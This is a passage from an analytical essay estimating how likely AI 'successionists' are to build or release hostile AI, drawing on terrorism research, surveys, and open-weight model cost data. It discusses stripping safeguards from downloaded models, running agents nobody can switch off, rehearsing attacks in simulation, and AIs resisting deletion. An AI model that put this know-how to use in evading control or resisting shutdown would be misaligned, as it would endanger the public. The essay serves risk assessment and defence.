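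A later study, *Understanding (non)involvement in terrorist violence* (Schuurman and Carthy, 2023), compared 103 extremists who had helped to plan, prepare or carry out terrorist attacks with 103 who had not. All 206 supported such violence in principle. Half were right-wing extremists and half were jihadists, and most came from North America or Europe. The table gives some of the differences between the two groups during the period when they held extremist views.

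| Circumstance | Involved in attacks | Not involved |
|---|---|---|
| Had access to guns or explosives | 81% | 38% |
| Said they intended to commit deadly violence | 68% | 29% |
| Worked or studied | 72% | 86% |
| Were raising children | 15% | 34% |
| Took part in nonviolent activism | 25% | 65% |
| Kept or widened their contact with people of other views | 13% | 48% |

The groups are equal in size by design, so the study doesn't show that half of all extremists become terrorists. The figures are also correlations. Access to weapons may encourage an attack, or someone who has already decided to attack may seek weapons. Reporters search an attacker's past for threats but rarely search a harmless person's, so the difference in stated intentions may be smaller than it looks.

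Schuurman and Carthy were surprised to find that members of extremist groups were *less* likely than unaffiliated extremists to be involved in attacks. Of the uninvolved, 83 percent had joined a group, compared with 56 percent of the involved. They suggest that many groups teach members to stay just within the law to avoid prison. But this depended on what the group taught. Among those involved in attacks, 78 percent had aligned themselves with a group or movement that considered violence the only effective strategy, compared with 17 percent of the uninvolved. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement and Aum differ in the same way in their teachings about violence.

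### Surveys of destructive wishes

Some people want destruction without belonging to any movement. Political scientists have tried to measure this wish with a "need for chaos" scale. *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux, 2023) defines this need as a desire for a new beginning through the destruction of order. The researchers developed the scale in eight American surveys with 10,921 participants. In the first survey, the average score was 0.17 on a range from 0 to 1, so most people rejected most of its statements.

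In *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues asked 12,250 people in four countries to rate a set of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One statement comes close to a wish for extinction. It says that the respondent fantasises about a natural disaster that kills most people and lets a few survivors begin again. Other statements were that society should be "burned to the ground" and that the respondent sometimes feels like "destroying beautiful things".

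The researchers then sorted people by their pattern of answers. A "high chaos" group averaged about 6 on every statement. It made up 5 percent of the sample in the United States, 3 percent in Britain, 10 percent in Canada and 8 percent in Australia. A second group of 8 to 13 percent, called "Rebuilders", wanted to tear down political institutions but had little desire for destruction for its own sake. They averaged 3.5 on the statement about fantasizing about a disaster, slightly toward disagreement.

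There are good reasons not to take the American figure literally, which would mean that more than 10 million adults fantasise about the death of most of humanity. The high chaos group agreed almost equally with every statement, including one about getting "a kick" out of natural disasters abroad, which is also how people answer when they click through a survey without reading it. Canada and Australia had the largest high chaos groups, but a different company ran the surveys there, so part of the difference between countries may come from the companies' panels. In Britain and the United States, people with middling scores were also more likely to admit that they didn't take surveys seriously.

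Petersen and colleagues tried to deal with careless agreement by adding two statements that someone who wanted chaos should reject. The overall spread of scores hardly changed, which is reassuring about the scale as a whole but doesn't show how many of the highest scorers meant what they said.

Even sincere answers may not express a wish to kill. In an interview with PsyPost (2022), one of the researchers said that a considerable fraction of the people who wanted upheaval imagined rebuilding institutions without violence. *Mindset to gain?* (Fitz, Stecula and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody knows whether people act on the willingness they express in these surveys. It adds that abstract survey questions often overstate support for political violence.

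Fitz and colleagues also tested how such people make choices, asking two samples, of 2,704 and 3,002 American adults, to choose between policies during budget disputes in Congress. In the first study, one deal would certainly save 2 million of 6 million jobs, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 6 million and a two-thirds chance of saving none. Both save 2 million jobs on average. Half the participants read the same choice in terms of jobs lost. People with a high need for chaos tended to gamble when the deals were described in jobs saved, but to take the certain deal when they were described in jobs lost. Someone who only wanted ruin should have gambled under either wording. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that many high scorers hope to gain something from upheaval and become cautious when they might lose.

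The surveys are relevant to successionism mainly as another reason to distrust small percentages in polls. They also identify people who are not successionists but might misuse AI because they enjoy destruction.

### What carries over to successionists

The extremists in the terrorism studies already believed in violence. Most professed successionists have never endorsed it, and many want to create a new kind of mind, so they are probably less likely than violent extremists to try to kill people. But the wish to create makes some dangerous acts easier to excuse. Unlike a bomber, someone who frees an AI that he believes to be kind may think he is harming nobody. Research on terrorism is therefore a better guide to deliberate attempts at extermination (step 5 on the scale of acts) than to well-meant releases (step 4).

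A career gives many successionists a reason to obey the law. Schuurman lists arrest and loss of income among the risks that deter militants, and an AI researcher has far more income to lose than most. Yet 72 percent of the people involved in attacks were working or studying, and Aum attracted scientists who could have had respectable careers. A good job probably lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. Close contact with people who disagree may help more, judging by Schuurman and Carthy's figures. If so, a believer who argues with sceptical colleagues is less worrying than one who lives and socialises only with fellow believers.

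Legal activism also seems to protect against violence, perhaps because it gives people another way to serve the cause. The nearest equivalent for a successionist is a job in AI, which may well keep him from doing anything illegal. Handing out leaflets plainly does less damage than planting bombs, but critics who regard capability work as the real danger would deny that working in AI does less damage than breaking the law.

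Many terrorists have a grievance, but few successionists seem to have one. They may acquire one if they come to believe that AIs can suffer. McCauley and Moskalenko describe a rare type of lone attacker who is sociable and idealistic and feels unusual sympathy for those he sees as victims. Their example is Clayton Waagner, who twice shut down abortion clinics across the United States with anthrax threats. He turned to action after holding the body of his stillborn granddaughter. Someone who felt as strongly about chatbots that companies retrain or delete might try to rescue one.

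The biggest difference between these people and some successionists is skill. Aum's scientists tried for years to make a working biological weapon and failed, and neither Bartkus nor Park is known to have had rare expertise. Some successionists train advanced AI models for a living and already have access to the systems they would need to build hostile AI. Few extremists act on their beliefs, but that is less reassuring when a single person who does could cause much more harm.

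### Why speech is a poor warning sign

An employer or a police force might hope to find the few dangerous believers by watching what people say. The difficulty is that harmless believers greatly outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 believer in 1,000 would build hostile AI. A test catches 90 percent of those who would and wrongly flags 5 percent of those who wouldn't. Among 100,000 believers there are 100 dangerous people, and the test catches 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the other 99,900. The share of flags that are right is

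90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8 percent,

or about 2 percent. For half the flags to be right, the test could wrongly flag no more than about 1 harmless believer in 1,100. If 1 believer in 100 would act, which is closer to McCauley and Moskalenko's figure for radicals, the original test would be right about 15 percent of the time.

No known test of speech is that accurate. In Schuurman and Carthy's data, a test that flagged everyone who said they intended deadly violence would catch 68 percent of the people who acted and wrongly flag 29 percent of those who didn't. If 1 person in 1,000 would act, only about 1 in 420 of the people it flagged would do so. Ordinary believers probably make fewer threats than the committed extremists in the study, so the rate of false alarms might be lower. But philosophical remarks about AI inheriting the Earth are much weaker evidence than a threat to kill.

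According to AM 920 The Answer's *Man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*, court papers suggest that Daniel Park, the man charged, had posted in an anti-natalist forum for nearly a decade and talked in 2016 of recruiting people to the movement. An investigator reading his posts in 2016 would have seen the same belief from many other people who never hurt anyone, and would have had to watch Park for nine years.

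False alarms also do harm. McCauley and Moskalenko warn that treating opinions as the threat can provoke a backlash among the many people who hold them peacefully. In the illustration, nearly 5,000 harmless people would come under suspicion, and some might develop a new grievance. In *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (2026), the two psychologists recommend encouraging nonviolent activism and addressing grievances without reinforcing extremist stories about them.

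They also suggest that means and opportunity may explain better than motive why so few radicals act. Humam al-Balawi wrote furious jihadist posts for months but did nothing until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan as an agent. That role got him close to American officers at a CIA base in Afghanistan, where he blew himself up. This suggests watching successionists for suspicious preparations instead of opinions. Access to powerful models is too common at an AI company to single anyone out. An employee who secretly copies a model's weights, or trains an agent to resist deletion without being assigned the work, gives far better grounds for an investigation than one who praises succession at a party.

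## Estimating what changes if building becomes cheap

A belief that almost nobody acts on can still lead to a hostile AI if enough people are able to build one. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio made this argument in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023). He reasoned that the brain is a biological machine, so people should eventually be able to build a machine that learns as well as they do. That machine would soon overtake them, partly because it could run many copies of itself and pool what the copies learned. Researchers already knew how to train AI to pursue goals, and a superintelligence whose goals left out human wellbeing could be catastrophic. Once the method for building such an AI is public, "it is enough that one or a few genocidal humans" use it.

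Bengio thought that violent people have done limited damage because they are fairly rare and because one person seldom has the means to cause a global catastrophe. A public recipe for dangerous AI would provide those means. A nuclear bomb takes huge capital and expertise to build, and it destroys a city or region at most. But if hardware kept getting cheaper, he expected that any hacker could write genocidal instructions for a freely available model, though the models of 2023 were too weak to carry them out.

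The people Bengio had in mind were driven by anger, hatred or psychosis, which describes few successionists. He also worried about researchers who want to create machines with emotions and consciousness. Their aim is closer to successionism, but any harm they caused would be unintended. Bengio conceded that being able to build a rogue AI doesn't mean someone will. To conclude that someone will, he needed a claim about how much people's motives vary.

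The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, but a black one would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks many cities would have been destroyed, because any large population includes a few people who would destroy one out of hatred, revenge, greed or delusion, or just to see what happened. He calls people who would act to destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them "the apocalyptic residual".

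Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at policing and governing itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

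In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) names a rough opposite of that hypothesis, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make ruin nearly inevitable. He says he assumed this for most of his life but has begun to doubt it. He also points out that a recipe for ruin depends on the state of the world as well as on the laws of physics. A germ causes a pandemic only if people's immune systems can't cope with it. Similarly, whether an AI agent is dangerous depends partly on how well people have secured their computers.

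Critch and Tsimerman classify the ways AI could be involved in killing everyone according to who intends the killing: nobody, a state, an institution, a few individuals or an AI. In their story about individuals, realistic simulations become a cheap consumer product, and people compete to commit the worst simulated atrocities. Jokes about destroying humanity make it harder to notice the people who mean it. Several groups then rehearse a global attack with their AI systems until they have fixed the flaws that would make it fail, and carry it out.

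Critch and Tsimerman assign no probability to this story. Their category of individuals would include a successionist who built an AI to exterminate humanity (step 5 on the scale of acts), but not one who freed an AI in the hope that it would be kind (step 4). Even if that AI then killed everyone, he would have intended no killing. An estimate of how many successionists would build hostile AI has to include both kinds.

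### A model of the number of builders

A simple estimate multiplies three numbers:

expected builders = people able to build × share who hold the view × share of those who would act.

If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − e^(−expected builders),

where *e* is about 2.718. When many people each have a small chance of acting, this gives almost the same answer as the formula applied earlier to the release of a rogue AI, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

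The table shows what this gives if 1 percent of able people hold the view. All the inputs are illustrations.

| People able to build | 1 believer in 100 would act | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | almost certain | over 99.9% | 10% |

Among 1,000 able people there are 10 believers, and if 1 in 1,000 believers would act, the expected number of builders is 0.01. With 100,000 able people and the same share of believers, it is 1. The chance of at least one builder is then 63 percent rather than 100, because an average of one includes many cases with none and some with several.

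The share of people who hold the view and the share of those people who would act on it have to refer to the same group. Suppose that, among people able to build a hostile AI, 1 percent accept succession and 1 in 1,000 of those would act, while only 0.1 percent want succession and 1 in 100 of those would act. Either pair gives one builder per 100,000 able people, but combining the wider group's size with the narrower group's rate would wrongly give ten. The mistake is easy to make because surveys tend to count people who find succession acceptable, whereas the believers most likely to act are those who think they have a duty to bring it about.

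The share who would act must also be a share of only those believers who already have the means. Lack of means is the only explanation for past inaction that, by definition, stops applying when costs fall. The number of able people already accounts for it, so counting it again in the share who would act would make the estimate too low.

People who can build advanced AI aren't a random sample of the public. Andrew Critch guesses that about 5 percent of AI professionals would embrace human extinction, which is much higher than the 1 percent used here. If 1,000 specialists can build advanced AI and 5 percent of them are believers, then 50 believers can build it. If the ability spreads to 100,000 people and only 1 percent of them are believers, that number rises to 1,000. This is a twentyfold increase, although the number of people able to build it has grown a hundredfold.

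The formula also assumes that nobody's decision affects anyone else's. If believers act only in groups of ten, an average of one builder means an average of 0.1 groups, and the chance of any attempt falls from 63 percent to about 10 percent. But a group could do more than one person acting alone, as Aum Shinrikyo did. Bostrom expects that the idea of destroying a city would occur to far more people once someone had done it. If each attempt inspired half an attempt on average, the expected total would double (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2), but the chance of any attempt happening at all would stay the same.

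### Why the share who would act matters most

Doubling any of the three inputs doubles the expected number of builders, but some inputs are more uncertain than others. An observer who has defined what counts as being able to build can estimate the number of able people from chip sales, model downloads and the size of the profession, perhaps to within a tenfold range. Surveys might narrow the share of believers to a thirtyfold range. Estimates of the share who would act run from about 1 in 100, the rough figure for political radicals, to 1 in a million or less.

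Those three ranges span about 1, 1.5 and 4 factors of ten. If the errors are independent and similar in shape, each input contributes to the uncertainty of the result in proportion to the square of its range, or 1, 2.25 and 16. The share who would act then accounts for about 83 percent of the uncertainty (16/19.25, measured on a logarithmic scale), so even an exact count of successionists would barely narrow the estimate.

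It will take a long time to learn from experience what share of believers would act. If *n* believers have the means and none of them acts, the true share who would act could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If none of a thousand believers acted, that would rule out only shares above 3 in 1,000, so there could still be three builders among the next thousand. Showing that fewer than 1 in 100,000 would act would require about 300,000 believers who had the means and did nothing, and there may not be that many successionists in the world.

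A single best guess hides this problem. Suppose there are 1,000 able believers, and an observer thinks it equally likely that 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000 of them would act. The chance of at least one builder is almost 100 percent in the first case and 1 percent in the second, so his overall estimate should be about 50 percent. If he instead uses the logarithmic midpoint of the two rates, about 1 in 3,200, he gets 27 percent. Neither estimate shows that he thinks a builder is either almost certain or very unlikely, with equal odds of each.

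### Three things that could become cheap

The number of people able to build hostile AI depends on what counts as building it. It may mean altering a model that someone else trained, running capable agents for long enough to do harm, or training AGI from scratch. The costs differ so much that a claim about one can't be applied to the others.

Altering an open-weight model is already cheap. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of such models in July 2026 and reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that their safeguards hardly hindered the tests. Anyone who has the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, though the altered model is no more capable than the original. The developer can't monitor or recall private copies, or ban the people who use them, so each release is permanent.

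What a builder can do therefore depends on how good the best downloadable models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) scored open-weight models on a broad index of ability and checked when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same scores. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, put the average gap at four months in the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a similar gap of 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete, with the best closed models handling tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones.

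The gap in hacking may be wider. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a different index. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Even so, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of much of the coding and agent work that companies pay Anthropic for.

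All these lags are measured from the date a closed model went on sale, though Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The lags imply that if a company sells a model capable of serious harm, people who want to strip its safeguards will probably have a similar model within three to seven months. The number of people able to cause such harm would then jump on the day of a release instead of rising gradually.

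Running agents is cheap by some measures. AISI had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. A run of 100 million tokens (pieces of words) cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese models. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. The network had no staff or software defending it, so a real one would be harder to attack.

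Those are the prices a company charges when thousands of customers share its computers, and the company can close an account. A builder who wants an agent that nobody else can switch off needs his own hardware. Raschka lists Ergo as having 1.1 trillion parameters. It uses 55 billion of them for each token, but all of them have to be in memory, where they take up 1,100 gigabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 14 chips, or 7 if the builder compresses the parameters to half a byte each and accepts some loss of quality. At an illustrative rent of $3 per chip per hour, 16 chips would cost about $420,000 a year. Someone on an ordinary salary couldn't afford that, but a successful founder easily could.

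Such costs are falling fast. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten each year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates a factor of thirteen each year since 2023, based on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Something that costs $420,000 today would cost $4,200 in about three years at the slowest of these rates, or in a little under two years at the fastest.

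A private machine may not get cheaper as quickly as a shared service. Also, prices are falling for a *fixed* level of ability. If defenders use better AI to repair their software in the meantime, an agent as good as today's will be cheap in 2029 but less dangerous than it would be now. Cheap agents increase the number of people able to do serious harm only if the agents can still cause it when they are released.

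Training AGI from scratch costs far more than either. Nobody knows how much, so the closest guide is what companies spend on their best current models. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates up to July 2026, in which the most expensive single training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. Final runs are also a small part of development spending. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only about $500 million of it on the final runs of models it released. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses for all purposes were $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). It has committed to roughly $800 billion more, by the count in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its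 S-1*.

A follower can spend much less, because it doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its guess for xAI's Grok 4, released six months earlier, is 5 × 10²⁶, about 86 times as many. Yet the two models scored nearly the same on Epoch's index of ability. Even the smaller training run is more than any amateur could manage. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, a plausible rate for an H100, the 16 chips in the earlier example would need about 29 years to train Kimi K2.5 and almost 2,500 years to train Grok 4.

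The number of organisations able to train large models is rising. Epoch AI projects from current trends that there will be about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. One company may train several, so these counts overstate the number of organisations. Each organisation employs many people, most of whom couldn't redirect a training run without their colleagues noticing.

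According to Nielsen, the American bomb designer Ted Taylor thought a crude nuclear bomb was alarmingly simple to make, and that most of the parts were easy to buy. Such bombs remained rare because the nuclear material was so hard to get. Computing power is the similar obstacle for someone training AI from scratch. But unlike plutonium, a trained model's weights can be downloaded, and whoever downloads them gets the results of the training without needing the computing power that went into it.

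### From an attempt to a success

The model so far counts people who would try. If each attempt has an independent chance *s* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − e^(−expected builders × *s*).

With one expected builder and a 1 percent chance of success, the result is about 1 percent. The next table shows the same calculation for the three meanings of "cheap". It again assumes that 1 percent of able people are believers and that 1 in 1,000 of those believers would act. The numbers of able people and the chances of success are also invented.

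| What the builder does | People able | Expected builders | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alters a model and runs it briefly on a rented service | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% |
| Runs capable agents on hardware he controls | 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Trains AGI from scratch | 200 | 0.002 | 1 in 10 | 0.02% |

In this example, someone will almost certainly make an amateur attempt, but it is very unlikely to matter. A serious attempt is unlikely to happen at all. The most worrying change would be if training became as accessible as running agents is in the second row. If 100,000 people could train AGI, with the same 1 in 10 chance of success, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 10 percent.

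There are several reasons to think *s* is low. An attacker has very little computing power compared with everyone else. Epoch AI puts the world's total at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, so an agent running on 16 of them would have less than a millionth of it. It could try to spread to other machines, as Bengio feared, but a model that needs 14 large chips can't run on a laptop. Defenders can buy access to closed models several months before anything similar is free to download, and use them to find and fix weaknesses. Companies that host models can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts, so builders who depend on a hosted model are the easiest to stop.

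But these safeguards don't cover downloaded models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported in August 2026 that the White House's voluntary review of advanced models covered some closed models but apparently no open ones so far. It also describes a dispute over who gains from open models. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Henry Papadatos, of the AI risk group SaferAI, calls this overstated, saying that a hospital can't change its tactics within a week the way a ransomware gang can.

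Delangue has a commercial interest in open models, but his disagreement with Papadatos is real and depends on whether attempts fail independently. Suppose 100 people try and each has a 1 percent chance of success. If the chances are independent, as when each attacker invents a new method, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent. If they all rely on the same weakness, and there is a 1 percent chance that defenders have failed to repair it, then either all 100 succeed or none does, and the probability of a catastrophe is only 1 percent. Delangue's claim is closer to the second case and Papadatos's to the first. Real attacks fall between the two, since many victims use the same software but some repair it much later than others.

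Large projects are hard to keep secret because staff may have second thoughts, and AI agents may also replace those staff. If a plan needs ten people besides its leader, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of backing out or reporting it, the chance that none of them does is about 11 percent. If agents do the work of nine of them, that chance rises to 80 percent. This matters more for successionists than for most people with extreme views, because their projects would need the sort of technical work that agents do well. A hosted model may refuse to help, as a colleague might, but an altered model probably won't.

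The small group in Critch and Tsimerman's story has AI assistants in place of a large organisation, and it can also rehearse its plan in simulation. A plan with 20 steps that each work 80 percent of the time succeeds about 1 percent of the time, but if practice raises each step to 99 percent, the plan succeeds about 82 percent of the time. However, the simulation would have to predict how thousands of defenders would respond to something they had never seen. Rehearsing against a network that doesn't fight back, like the one in AISI's test, would make a builder far too confident.

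### The assumptions that decide the answer

If building becomes easy, the outcome depends heavily on whether one success is enough to destroy civilisation. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people can make a weapon with a year of work. If the weapon is a single small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably escape destruction. If it is a germ that kills billions after one release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years, because some group would make and release it.

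A hostile AI could resemble either. An agent that damages some companies before its owner runs out of money is more like the small bomb. The danger then depends on the total number of attempts, and the world could absorb a few. If it took 100 successes to devastate civilisation and every attempt succeeded, devastation would become roughly as likely as not at about 100 builders. If 1 percent of able people held the belief and 1 in 1,000 believers acted on it, that would take 10 million able people. An AI that improves itself, spreads and can't be recalled is more like the germ, and then even one builder is too many. Today's downloadable agents look much more like the bomb. They can copy themselves in experiments, but no open-weight model is known to have kept running for long while people tried to remove it.

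The risk also depends on what share of believers would act and how likely an attempt is to succeed, and better cost data would settle neither. Someone who thinks that 1 believer in 100 would act, and that one success would be enough to cause a catastrophe, should be alarmed well before training AGI becomes cheap. A reader could accept every cost figure above and still be fairly calm if they think the share is 1 in 100,000 and that defenders usually fix a weakness before most attackers can exploit it.

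Successionists are also only part of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. Suppose, for illustration, that the expected number of builders is 0.01 among successionists and 0.1 among people with other motives, such as revenge or extortion. The chance of at least one attempt is then 10.4 percent. Persuading half of the successionists to drop the belief would lower it to 10.0 percent, while halving the number of people able to build would lower it to 5.4 percent. Persuasion would help more if successionists made up most of the people willing to act, but nobody has shown that they do.
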